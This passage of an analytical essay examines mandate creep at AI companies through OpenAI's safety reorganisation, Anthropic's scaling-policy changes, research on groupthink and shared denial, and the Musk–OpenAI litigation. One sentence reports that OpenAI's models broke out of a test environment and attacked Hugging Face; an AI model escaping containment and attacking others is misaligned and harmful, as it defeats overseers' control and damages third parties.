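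OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this, but the Financial Times did not withdraw its report. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) gives both accounts. A company spokesperson said that OpenAI's research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. Nobody disputes that senior staff in different teams now handle different risks.

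OpenAI has a reasonable case for organising the work this way. A specialist in biology may learn more about a model by sitting with the people who train it, and all the specialists still answer to one person. Nobody appears to have lost a job. Constantin is concerned that no single team now looks at all the risks together. This would matter most when risks combine, for instance if a model with only moderate skill in biology were good enough at hacking to steal a laboratory's files.

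The timing made the report more worrying. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. ETV Bharat noted that several senior people had also recently left OpenAI, including the safety leader Johannes Heidecke.

Managers can usually reassign staff without asking the board, and OpenAI's safety mandate is intact if the same tests still take place and someone can still stop a release. The danger is that the tests become less thorough because nobody is responsible for combining the results. OpenAI would then have relaxed a limit without anyone deciding to, and its board might not find out, since each specialist's report could look much the same as before. It is unclear from public accounts whether this has happened.

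### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic attached a limit to its founding case from the start. In its 2023 essay, it said it planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain level of capability only if it could meet safety standards. It made that commitment in September, in its Responsible Scaling Policy. If a model reached a threshold, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would put stricter safeguards in place, or pause if it couldn't do so in time. The promise to pause was a good answer to people who doubted that a careful company should compete at the frontier.

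The policy changed how Anthropic behaved. In May 2025 the company could no longer argue convincingly that its models posed little risk of helping novices produce chemical or biological weapons, so it activated the stricter safeguards. Karnofsky, who advised on the policy before leading the 2026 rewrite, believes that without this policy or one very like it, Anthropic would not have made its models as hard to trick into helping with such weapons.

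Over the same period, Anthropic loosened some of the details. In October 2024 it extended the maximum interval between comprehensive tests from three months to six, saying that frequent rounds left teams too little time to improve the tests. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it activated the stricter safeguards, it narrowed its security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. A forum post, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, asked what a commitment means if a company can walk it back without public scrutiny. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic had a defined process for changes, including board approval.

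The exception to the pause had also broadened. Williams and Freund point out that the 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, Anthropic could loosen them if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the general promise to pause. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, protecting models against theft by most state-backed hackers is now a recommendation to the industry. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead over everyone else, or if all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures that it hasn't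 yet matched.

In 2026 Anthropic removed the condition that it would stop building frontier models if necessary. Its main reason was similar to the argument in the founding essay. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would determine how fast AI advanced, and the more careful ones would no longer be able to study how to make it safe. Similar reasoning had justified building frontier models under that condition in 2023.

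The company also gave reasons from experience. Its test results had been ambiguous. The models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could not argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high, and by the time slower laboratory studies finished, stronger models were available. The American government had shifted its focus towards competitiveness. According to a report from the research organisation RAND, some of the security that the highest levels might have required was not currently possible for anyone. Karnofsky added that the old policy had distorted the company's risk assessments. Anthropic had a strong incentive not to notice that it had crossed a threshold, because its leaders thought they might reach the next ones within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to meet the requirements by then without something close to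 a pause.

Karnofsky conceded that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. Futurism said the change contradicted the company's whole reason for existing, and noted that on the same day the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had given Anthropic an ultimatum to relax its limits on military use. Commercial and competitive pressure is a more plausible influence on the change than the Pentagon. The dispute with Hegseth was about mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, which the Responsible Scaling Policy does not cover, and Karnofsky had been pushing for the rewrite for about a year. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

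Williams and Freund, in a more careful criticism, think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model whose risks are unacceptable, because publishing a report that discloses high risk won't cause the outcry that breaking a promise to pause would have. They also argue that if the problem is that no company can stop alone, Anthropic should press harder for regulation. Anthropic has pressed for a disclosure law, though such a law wouldn't make any company pause. In *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, it argued that a law would prevent developers from withdrawing safety disclosures that are now voluntary.

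Even so, Williams and Freund mildly favoured the new policy. They preferred an honest statement of what the company would do to a promise it probably wouldn't have kept. Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard. It also took on new duties: to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, to include some models it uses only internally, and in certain cases to submit the report to outside reviewers.

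This was a mandate revision under the three-part test. The policy requires the board to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, and Anthropic published the new text and its reasons. People who trusted the old promise may fairly feel let down, but they did not give the mandate.

Creep could still follow from a revision that the board approved. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* reported that Chris Painter, a director at METR, liked the new reports but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect. A fixed threshold forces a decision when a model reaches it, but under a more flexible policy each release may only have to look acceptable beside the previous one. The July 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* lists four new versions since February. Its changelog compares each version with the one before, so a board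 member who wanted to know how far the company had moved would need to compare the latest text with the one from September 2023.

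## Does groupthink explain it?

The argument that led safety researchers into business had gaps that a reader on an online forum could spot, yet many able people inside the companies acted on it. People often explain this kind of thing as groupthink, the psychologist Irving Janis's name for a group's striving for agreement at the expense of testing its assumptions. The word is now used for almost any shared mistake, but Janis meant something much more specific, and a good deal of his theory has held up badly.

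### Janis's theory and its test record

Janis based his original theory of groupthink on four disastrous American decisions, which Esser (1998) lists in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*: Admiral Kimmel's neglect of Pearl Harbor's defences in 1941, Truman's advance into North Korea, Kennedy's invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs, and Johnson's escalation in Vietnam. Janis compared these with two decisions that went well, the Marshall Plan and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis. He later added a fifth failure, Nixon's cover-up of the Watergate burglary.

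*Beyond Fiasco* (Aldag and Fuller, 1993) sets out the theory's full causal chain. It starts with a cohesive group, one whose members value belonging to it. Janis thought cohesion was necessary for groupthink but not sufficient. Groupthink becomes likely if the group has little contact with outsiders, its leader pushes a preferred answer, it has no set procedure for weighing options, and its members have similar backgrounds and beliefs. Stress adds to the risk. It may come from an outside threat, when no member expects to find a better response than the leader's, or from members losing confidence because of a recent failure, a very hard task or a moral dilemma.

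Groupthink has eight symptoms. Members believe the group is invulnerable and inherently moral, collectively explain away warnings, and stereotype their opponents. They keep their doubts to themselves, pressure anyone who voices dissent, and mistake silence for unanimity. Some become "mindguards", who keep unwelcome information from the rest. The group then decides badly, considering few alternatives and only some of its objectives. It never re-examines the option it prefers or those it rejected, searches poorly for information, interprets what it finds with bias, and makes no plan in case its choice fails.

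Parts of Janis's account fit the invented screening team from the start of the report. People who believe they are preventing a pandemic may well see their group as inherently moral, and the team never reconsidered asking the committee, an option it had passed over in spring. But the fit is loose, because Janis was explaining momentous decisions that a small group made under stress. The screening team widened its job in small, routine steps, and nobody sat down to decide whether it should.

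The theory has also had trouble explaining the group decisions it was developed for. Aldag and Fuller found no study that had tested all of it, and none whose results all agreed with it. Most of the support came from looking back at known disasters, and people who know that a decision ended badly tend to infer that the process was bad too. Studying mainly disasters also leaves few successes to compare them with. If successful groups were just as close-knit and confident, closeness and confidence can't explain the failures. Experiments might have settled this, but Aldag wrote in The Psychologist, more than twenty years after his critique with Fuller, that Janis apparently considered them sterile and artificial.

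Janis thought cohesion was the most important condition for groupthink, but it has the weakest support. Esser reviewed eleven laboratory studies. Several varied cohesion, for example by grouping friends or strangers together or by telling members that their personalities matched. Some of these found no effect, and in one, members of the less cohesive groups held back more, the opposite of what Janis expected. A 1978 experiment gave the theory more support. Its groups voiced the least disagreement when the researcher had told them both that they were compatible and that they should cooperate because time was short. Esser also cites a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of separate studies, of nine experiments that found no overall relationship between cohesion and the quality of decisions. Its data did suggest that large groups may decide worse when they are held together by mutual liking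 rather than commitment to the task.

Directive leadership has much better support. In one experiment, student teams whose leader pressed for a particular solution suggested fewer solutions and used fewer of the available facts than teams with an open leader. Three other experiments in Esser's review found similar results. Aldag and Fuller caution that this is true almost by definition, since a leader who shuts down discussion of alternatives has already made the group's survey of them incomplete. Still, a 1992 comparison of ten historical decisions found that a group's striving for agreement was strongly linked to faults in its structure and procedures, but only weakly to its cohesion.

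Esser thought it was too early to accept or reject the groupthink theory, and valued it mostly for the ideas it had prompted. At an AI company, friendship and a strong sense of mission among staff are poor evidence of bad decisions. Better evidence would be that senior people announce their views before anyone else has spoken, and a board could find that out fairly easily.

### Polarisation, silence and unshared facts

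Three narrower effects have firmer experimental support, and none of them needs a crisis or a close-knit group.

Group polarisation occurs when discussion moves a group further in the direction its members already leaned. In a 1969 experiment by Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni, French school pupils who mildly approved of President de Gaulle approved of him more after discussing him, and their mild dislike of Americans also grew stronger. A group that leans one way produces more arguments for that side, and some of those arguments are new to each member. People also like to seem at least as committed as their colleagues to a view the group values.

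Suppose six members of a safety team privately rate their willingness to block a borderline topic from 0 to 10, and the average is 6. After an hour's discussion, it might be 7. The team blocks the topic, and the next recruit learns that this is what the team normally does. Polarisation strengthens a team's initial leaning, so a product team that leaned towards release would move further towards release. Polarisation therefore doesn't by itself predict that safety work will grow. But people who worry about misuse presumably choose to work on it, which would make a safety team lean towards blocking from the start.

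The management scholar Glen Whyte argued in 1989 that polarisation helps explain the disasters that Janis attributed to groupthink. As Aldag and Fuller describe it, he combined polarisation and pressure for uniformity with framing effects, in which people choose differently when the same options are described differently. People are more inclined to gamble when they see a choice as one between losses, and discussion can strengthen that inclination. The claim that a careful AI company must keep building or lose to careless ones is such a frame, because it makes holding back look like a certain loss.

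In pluralistic ignorance, members of a group privately doubt something, but nobody objects because each thinks the others agree with it. Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller surveyed Princeton students in the early 1990s and found that the students were less comfortable with campus drinking habits than they believed the average student was. Jerry Harvey, a management expert, called a related problem the Abilene paradox. In his story, a family makes a long, hot drive to Abilene, Texas, for a dinner none of them wanted, because each thinks the others want to go.

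This may be the closest match to mandate creep. When the screening team starts keeping files on users, every member might think the team has gone too far but assume somebody approved it. Nobody has to be pressured into agreeing, because nobody objects. The step then becomes a precedent, and new members have even less reason to suspect that their colleagues have doubts. Something similar may happen in high politics. According to Esser's review, the psychologist Clark McCauley re-examined six decisions that looked like groupthink and concluded that in two of them, the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam, some advisers went along in public without being convinced. This kind of agreement is fragile, because one person who asks "are we allowed to do this?" may find that everyone else had the same question.

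A group can also make a bad decision when all its members speak honestly but nobody mentions the facts that matter. Psychologists study this with "hidden profile" tasks, in which each member gets some facts that everyone has and some that nobody else has. The researchers divide the facts so that each member's own set points to a worse option, while the full set points to the best one.

Suppose three members of the screening team are deciding whether to keep conversations beyond thirty days. All three know two reasons for keeping them: stored conversations help to debug the classifier and might reveal split-up questions. Each also knows one reason against that the others have not heard. The engineer knows that a cheaper method would work without stored text. The reviewer knows that most of the suspicious accounts belong to students. The lawyer remembers that the committee turned down a similar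 request last year. Each would keep the conversations, because each knows two reasons for and only one against, even though the three together know two reasons for and three against.

Groups handle such tasks badly, mainly because they talk about what everyone already knows. In 2012, Lu, Yuan and McLeod published a meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies spanning 25 years. Groups whose members each held only some of the facts were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had every fact, according to the summary in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing in a naturalistic group*. *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) reports two further results. Decision quality correlated at r = 0.56 with how fully a group pooled its unshared facts, but at only r = 0.25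 with how much it concentrated its discussion on them. Squaring these correlations shows that the two measures account statistically for about 31% and 6% of the variation in decision quality. Mentioning all the unshared facts seems to matter more than discussing them at length.

Groups make worse decisions when members announce their preferences early. In an experiment that Nicholson and colleagues describe, 40% of groups found the best answer when members exchanged facts before preferences, and 7% when they started with preferences. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* (Fiedler, Hofferbert and Wöllert, 2018) found that people also gave extra weight to points they had heard repeatedly, even after a warning to ignore the repetition and even when the same speaker kept making the same point. Staff who hear every week why their company has to be at the frontier may likewise give that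 argument extra weight because it is repeated.

Laboratory groups differ from real teams, so experiments could overstate or understate the problem. Lumen Learning's textbook chapter *Group Decision Making* notes that experimenters usually give people more information than they would have at work. But the screening team has months to find the missing facts and could look up its mandate. The danger is greatest for knowledge about the mandate itself, since the lawyer may be the only person on the team who remembers why the committee set the limit.

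### Bénabou's model of shared denial

None of this explains why people would ignore bad news that everyone in the room has seen. *Groupthink*, by the economist Roland Bénabou (2013), models how that could happen. In the model, every member gets the same news, so nobody has to infer anything from what colleagues do, and there is no reward for conforming. The members are rational except that they enjoy hope, suffer from dread, and have some ability to persuade themselves that bad news was good.

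A group works on a joint project, and news arrives about how well it is likely to go. Each member then decides whether to put in effort. At the end, member i can expect to receive

Uᵢ = θ[αeᵢ + (1 − α)e₋ᵢ]

where:

- Uᵢ is the member's payoff from the project, before subtracting the cost of effort, c.
- θ is the value of working on the project. It equals θ_H after good news and a lower number, θ_L, after bad news.
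- eᵢ is the member's own effort, either 1 or 0.
- e₋ᵢ is the average effort of the other members.
- α is the weight on the member's own effort, and 1 − α is the weight on everyone else's. The larger 1 − α is, the more the member depends on colleagues.

While waiting for the result, each member also feels pleasure or dread equal to s times the payoff they expect. Good news has probability q. A member who accepts bad news stops working. A member who denies it keeps working and keeps some hope. But people who always deny bad news know that they do, so they believe things are going well only with probability q.

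Denial spreads when θ_L is below zero, so that carrying on after bad news does harm. If colleagues ignore the news and carry on, they make the future worse for everyone, and a member who faces the facts has more to dread. Looking away therefore becomes more tempting. If θ_L is above zero, the colleagues' misplaced enthusiasm still does some good, which makes the bad news easier to accept, and denial limits itself. Bénabou calls this the "Mutually Assured Delusion" principle. Dependence can be strong enough that a group could settle into either shared realism or shared denial. For some values of s, both are stable if

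(1 − q)(θ_H − θ_L) < (1 − α)(−θ_L).

The right-hand side is the harm a member suffers from everyone else's denial. The left-hand side depends on how much better the good state is than the bad one and how likely bad news was in the first place.

Take a team of five whose efforts all count equally, so α = 0.2. Let θ_H = 5, θ_L = −5, q = 0.8, c = 0.5 and s = 0.25. To keep the sums short, assume that members value the future as much as the present and that deceiving oneself costs nothing. The condition holds, since 0.2 × 10 = 2 is less than 0.8 × 5 = 4. After bad news, one member's total payoff, with hope and dread included, is:

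| | The other four face the news | The other four deny it |
|---|---|---|
| **This member faces it** | 0 | −5 |
| **This member denies it** | −0.25 | −4.75 |

If the other four members accept the news, the project stops, and a fifth who also accepts it gets 0. If the fifth denied it, they would lose 0.5 from effort and 1 from the harm that effort does (0.2 × −5), and gain 1.25 from hope (0.25 × 5). Accepting the news is therefore better by 0.25.

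If the other four deny the news, they do 4 of harm to the fifth member (0.8 × −5). Facing the news adds 1 of dread, for a total of −5. Joining the denial raises the harm to 5 and takes 0.5 of effort, but replaces the dread with 0.75 of hope, which is 0.25 × (0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5). The total is −4.75, so denial is now better by 0.25. Everyone would be far better off if all five faced the news, but a member who faces it alone is worse off than one who joins the denial.

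Bénabou extends the model to hierarchies. A worker can lose a job if the manager is deluded, whereas the manager loses little if a worker is, so workers tend to adopt their managers' attitude to bad news. This agrees with the evidence on directive leaders, although the mechanism in the model is workers' dependence on managers, not how leaders run meetings. The model also explains why an organisation may sincerely want to protect dissenters before anything has gone wrong, but refuse to listen to one once people have invested in a hopeful belief.

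How well the model fits AI companies depends on what their staff might be wrong about. If a safety team runs extra tests that are slightly useful but not worth the effort, θ_L is above zero and the model gives no reason to expect the team's overconfidence to spread. If a company is building a system it can't control, θ_L is well below zero. Bénabou expected shared denial mostly where people have few ways out. Skilled AI researchers can find another job within weeks, which makes shared denial less likely, but much of their wealth may be in the company's shares, and leaving wouldn't protect them from a danger to the whole world. Bénabou gives global warming as an example of such a danger.

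The model shows only that rational people could behave like this. Bénabou noted that nobody had yet formally studied self-serving belief across a whole firm or market. The evidence about individuals is better. In two experiments, people who learned how they ranked on intelligence adjusted their opinion of themselves too little after bad news, and less than after good news. A study of the 2008 financial crisis found that managers who packaged mortgages for sale were more likely to buy a house at the peak of the market than property lawyers or analysts who covered other industries, which suggests the managers believed in what they were selling.

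### What AI company staff believe

Evidence from inside AI companies is mostly indirect. The most dramatic display of agreement came in November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned, and Altman was back within days. The staff had in effect overruled the board that gave them their mandate, but they did it openly and all at once, whereas mandate creep is gradual and unannounced. The letter is also weak evidence of shared belief, because employees could see who had signed, and many of them stood to make money from a planned share sale that the crisis had put at risk. Some must have signed out of conviction, some out of self-interest and some because everyone else had, and we can't tell from the total how many signed for each reason.

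A much smaller letter, from June 2024, is some evidence of the opposite. Thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two with ties to Google DeepMind, called for a right to warn the public about dangers from AI. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism and to support a culture in which staff can speak openly. The four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously, which suggests they feared consequences for open dissent. That would be a sign of self-censorship. But thirteen people is a tiny share of the industry's workforce, and we can't tell from the letter how many of their colleagues had similar doubts.

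People who leave can speak more freely. Jan Leike, one of the two leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team, wrote on resigning in May 2024 that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Such accounts come disproportionately from people who disagreed, because contented staff have little reason to publish theirs. Some unhappy staff kept quiet too. Until that month, OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. When a group of doubters leaves, as Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, the average opinion among those who stay also shifts, even if nobody changes their mind.

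Karnofsky's admission that Anthropic had an incentive not to notice a crossed threshold is more useful evidence, because he was defending the company and was in a position to know. Such an incentive is the motive Bénabou's model requires. The admission is still one person's judgement, and Anthropic activated stricter safeguards in 2025, which a group in full denial would not have done.

To find pluralistic ignorance, researchers would have to ask staff in private what they think and what they believe their colleagues think, as Prentice and Miller did with students. A gap between the two answers would be good evidence of it. Without such a survey, outsiders can't tell whether staff are convinced or are keeping quiet about their doubts.

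Agreement alone isn't a sign of groupthink. Aldag and Fuller point out that pressure for consensus and belief in the group's decision are common in groups that work well, and that converging on the majority view is good when the majority is right. They make the same objection to a study of the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster. The study found that signs of groupthink increased during the last day before launch, but any group settling on an answer would show more agreement as the deadline approached.

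One way to tell the difference is to ask where the agreement came from. Ten engineers who each ran their own tests and reached the same conclusion provide close to ten pieces of evidence, while ten who all heard the same talk from a founder provide closer to one. Recruitment complicates this, because people who think a careful company should build powerful AI are more likely to apply to one. They agreed before they met, so neither pressure nor evidence is needed to explain their agreement.

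Group pressure is a poor explanation for why Anthropic's founders believed in scaling laws. They had measurements to support the belief, it made predictions that could have failed, and people at rival companies with strong incentives to disagree came to the same view. The belief that the world is safer when careful people build powerful models has not been tested this way, because nobody can observe what would have happened if those people had held back. Staff may hear both beliefs in the same meetings and hold them with equal confidence, and the success of the first can easily make the second seem better supported than it is.

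## Was it deception or a sincerely shared belief?

When an organisation goes far beyond its original task, outsiders often suspect that its leaders planned this from the start and lied about it. The leaders usually reply that they believed what they said. The case can count as mandate creep either way, but anyone who wants to assign blame or prevent a repeat has to know which account is true.

### Four explanations

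The invented screening team reported its customer vetting to the board's risk committee in one line, "customer consultations: 14", which no member understood. This was deception if the head of the team chose those words because she knew the committee would object to the vetting. It was self-deception if she half suspected that the vetting was outside the mandate and avoided rereading the mandate because she didn't want to give the work up. But everyone on the team may have sincerely seen keeping dangerous customers away as part of preventing a biological attack, and "consultation" may simply have been their word for it. In that case they shared a framing and didn't realise there was anything to explain.

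The remaining possibility is a mixture of deception and sincere belief. The head may like the influence that the vetting gives her and tell her staff that it stops terrorists, while doubting that it prevents anything. They believe her and work hard at it. The team looks sincere to outsiders because nearly everyone on it believes in the work.

A deceiver is responsible for the committee's false belief as well as for exceeding the mandate. People who sincerely share a framing may have been careless, since they could have looked up the mandate, but they haven't cheated anyone. Self-deception is harder to judge. The head of the team didn't know she was breaking a limit, but only because she took care not to find out.

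The remedies differ even more. If the head lied, the committee should replace her and read the team's records itself instead of relying on her summaries. If the whole team shares the framing, replacing her will achieve little, because a successor from the team would see the job the same way. An outsider who compared the work with the written mandate would help more. If people deceived themselves, the committee could change what they gain by not knowing, for instance by making sure nobody's bonus depends on which customers the team approves. In the mixed case, it might be enough to tell the staff what the committee had actually decided, since some of them would probably refuse to continue.

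### What evidence separates them?

People who lie to a mandate-giver often have to discuss the truth with someone, so an investigator should compare their private messages with their public reasons. The screening team probably believes what it tells the committee if its internal chat about customers is mostly about pathogens, and probably doesn't if the chat is mostly about which sales will close. A match can't rule out self-deception, because people who have persuaded themselves write the same things in private. Private messages are also less revealing when staff expect a lawyer to read them and choose their words carefully.

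Deliberately concealing facts from whoever gave the mandate is also strong evidence of deception, because people rarely hide something they think their superiors would welcome. But it is hard to show that an omission was deliberate, since people also leave out things that seem too trivial to report.

Insiders' reactions when the facts come out can show how many of them already knew. If staff are shocked to learn that the committee never approved the files on users, they were presumably acting in good faith. If junior staff are shocked but their managers are not, that suggests a mixture of deception by the managers and sincere belief among the junior staff.

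Leaders who give up money or power to act on their stated reason probably believe it. If the head of the screening team recommends turning away the company's largest customer, she probably isn't vetting customers just to please the sales department. Gaining money or power is only weak evidence of insincerity, because sincere people often benefit from what they believe in.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how such evidence combines. An investigator starts with even odds between shared framing and deception. She reads the team's private messages and finds that they match its public reasons. She judges that a match is 80% likely if the framing is sincere and 20% likely if the team is deceiving the board. By Bayes' rule, she multiplies her odds by the ratio of the two figures:

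1 × 80/20 = 4

The odds are now 4 to 1 in favour of shared framing, a probability of 80%. She then discovers that the team concealed its stored conversations from the board, which she considers 10% likely under shared framing and 60% likely under deception:

4 × 10/60 = 2/3

The odds of shared framing are now 2 to 3, so its probability has fallen to 40%. The concealment outweighs the matching messages because it is six times as likely under deception, while they were only four times as likely under shared framing.

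The answer depends heavily on her estimates. If sincere teams often fail to report things, she might put that figure at 30% instead of 10%, and would end at 67%. She also assumes that the two findings are independent under each explanation. A team that hides files may well tidy up its messages too, and then the match would be weaker evidence.

Leaving out an explanation can distort the result even more. Suppose she adds the mixture and gives all three explanations an equal chance at the start:

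| Explanation | Messages match | Facts concealed | Both | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared framing | 80% | 10% | 8% | 16% |
| Deception | 20% | 60% | 12% | 24% |
| Mixture | 60% | 50% | 30% | 60% |

The explanation she had ignored is now the most likely, because it accounts for both the sincere messages that many sent and the concealment by a few.

### Musk's case against OpenAI

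Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made an unusual amount of this evidence public. Musk co-founded OpenAI, gave it $38 million in its early years and left in February 2018. In 2024 he sued the company, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman, accusing them of stealing a charity. He also sued Microsoft for helping them. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that the trial evidence included hundreds of pages of private emails, texts and meeting notes, as well as Brockman's diaries.

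Musk's claims included fraud, breach of a charitable trust and unjust enrichment. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026), he argued that he had given his money on the condition that OpenAI would be open source and remain a non-profit.

Musk's own correspondence weakens the claim about openness. OpenAI (2024) published an email in which another co-founder, Ilya Sutskever, told him that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, and that they did not need to share the science. Musk answered "Yup". But in its tax filing for 2016, OpenAI wrote that it wanted to share its plans openly. If the founders misled anyone about openness, it was the public and perhaps other donors, not Musk.

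The emails on profit, many of which OpenAI (2024) released in December 2024, are harder to interpret. In November 2015, before the launch, Musk suggested that an ordinary company with a parallel non-profit would probably work better than what Altman proposed. By July 2017, Musk, Brockman and Sutskever all thought a non-profit might no longer be the right structure, largely because of the cost of computing power. Sutskever wrote that month that OpenAI would need up to $10 billion of hardware. The non-profit raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from everyone else. In September, Musk had a for-profit company registered as OpenAI's proposed new form. Negotiations over the new structure then collapsed because he demanded control.

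The founders' private messages about the need for capital match the reason OpenAI gave publicly when it created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. But they had other motives. On 20 September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever admitted to Musk and Altman that they had let the prospect of a financial return drive their decisions, and that "we did not speak our full truth during the negotiation". In a diary entry quoted by The Republic, Brockman considered switching to a for-profit and wrote, "Making the money for us sounds great and all". Musk was also thinking about appearances. According to notes of a call that month, he said that while changing the structure they "must tell the story and not lose moral high ground".

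Musk's best evidence of concealment comes from the following weeks. He had said he would stop funding OpenAI until the others firmly committed to stay, because otherwise he was a fool paying for their start-up. Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the non-profit. Shivon Zilis, Musk's liaison with OpenAI, told him that Brockman wanted to continue with it too. But on 6 November Brockman wrote privately that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp", meaning a for-profit company with a public purpose. He added that they could not claim to be committed to the non-profit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie".

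In *The truth Elon left out* (2026), OpenAI replied to Musk's use of these notes and printed longer extracts. Musk had asked Brockman and Sutskever to commit to the non-profit by giving him two more board seats and agreeing not to quit for a time. OpenAI says they never accepted, because agreeing and then creating a for-profit without him would have been deceptive. It also says that nobody lied to Musk and that their preference was no secret.

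The context of the sentence about a lie helps OpenAI's case. Brockman was explaining why they should not make a promise, and in the same entry he drafted a more honest statement, that they had concerns and wanted to see how fundraising went. The context helps much less with another line, in which he predicted that if they converted, Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him". That prediction is hard to explain if their preference was no secret. In January 2018, almost three months after his note about truly wanting something else, Brockman wrote to Musk that OpenAI must try its best to remain a non-profit. But in the same email he also said that people were much keener to invest than to donate, and that Altman was working on a new way to raise money.

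Brockman and Sutskever also acted against their own interest at least once. In their message of 20 September, they objected that Musk's terms could give him absolute control over AGI, and they offered to give up shares and personal control. Musk ended the talks nine minutes later. The two had been negotiating for his money and support, so their worry about his power was probably sincere.

The founders seem to have believed that the mission needed billions of dollars, and some of them also liked the idea of getting rich. For a few months they were not candid with Musk about what they wanted. But OpenAI did not hide the for-profit subsidiary from him. It sent him the announcement in advance, and his only comment was that it should make clear he had no financial interest. These records do not fit well with the idea that the founders planned from the outset to turn a charity into a business,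 especially since Musk suggested an ordinary company in 2015. However, OpenAI selected most of the documents, so a fuller set could change this conclusion.

No court has decided whether OpenAI's founders deceived Musk. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring. According to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, she found the founders' emails "highly suggestive" but called it a toss-up whether a charitable trust had existed. In January 2026 she let the fraud and trust claims go to trial, citing Zilis's email and Brockman's note about a lie. This meant only that there was enough evidence for a jury to consider. Musk dropped the fraud claims shortly before the trial. Fortune (2026) reported that this left breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, neither of which requires proof of a lie.

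On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, a nine-person advisory jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted the finding. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) notes that the jurors answered only the questions about timing on their verdict form. They found that Musk knew of the conduct he complained about as early as 2021. The verdict doesn't establish whether anyone deceived him in 2017, because a person can discover a deception and still sue too late.

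Both sides claimed more than the jury had decided. CBS News, in *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, quotes Musk calling the verdict a "calendar technicality". That description is fair, but he also wrote that there was no question Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity. OpenAI's lawyer took the verdict as confirmation that the suit was a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor.

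On 19 May Musk asked the judge for a separate final judgment on these claims so that he could appeal at once. The judge had not granted it, and Musk had not yet appealed, when Mondaq's Chinese-language legal article *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026) reviewed the case later that year. The court had appointed a mediator in July, and the parties were still litigating Musk's antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims.

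### The Iraq inquiries

Official inquiries have looked at the same question with much better access to private papers. In March 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq after demanding that it cooperate with UN inspectors looking for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. No such weapons were found. A limited demand had led to a war, but the two governments decided on the invasion openly, so Iraq is more useful here as evidence about belief than as an example of mandate creep.

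The American inquiry was unusually thorough about the intelligence itself. Staff working on the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) interviewed more than 200 people and obtained over 30,000 pages of documents beyond the initial 15,000. They ignored post-invasion findings as far as they could until they had finished with the pre-war material. This was a sensible precaution against hindsight, the weakness that Aldag and Fuller found in many studies of groupthink.

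The committee concluded that the intelligence agencies had a "collective presumption" that Iraq had an active and growing weapons programme. CNN (2004) quoted its finding that a "group-think dynamic" led them to treat ambiguous evidence as conclusive. The agencies also played down evidence against the programme and did not use their own procedures for challenging assumptions. The committee used the word groupthink loosely, since Janis had in mind a small, close-knit group rather than several large agencies. But a shared assumption can distort how people read new evidence even if they never meet.

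That conclusion was about analysts. The committee's members disagreed over whether officials had pressured the analysts, and left politicians' public statements to a second phase. The White House refused to hand over the president's daily intelligence briefs on Iraq, so the committee couldn't fully determine what he and his advisers had been told. When the committee published its last reports in 2008, its chairman, Jay Rockefeller, was much harsher. According to FAS's *Senate Committee Issues Reports on Pre-War Iraq Intel*, he said the administration had repeatedly presented intelligence as fact when it was "unsubstantiated, contradicted, or even non-existent". Even this shows only that the claims went beyond the evidence. Officials who made them may have known that or may never have checked.

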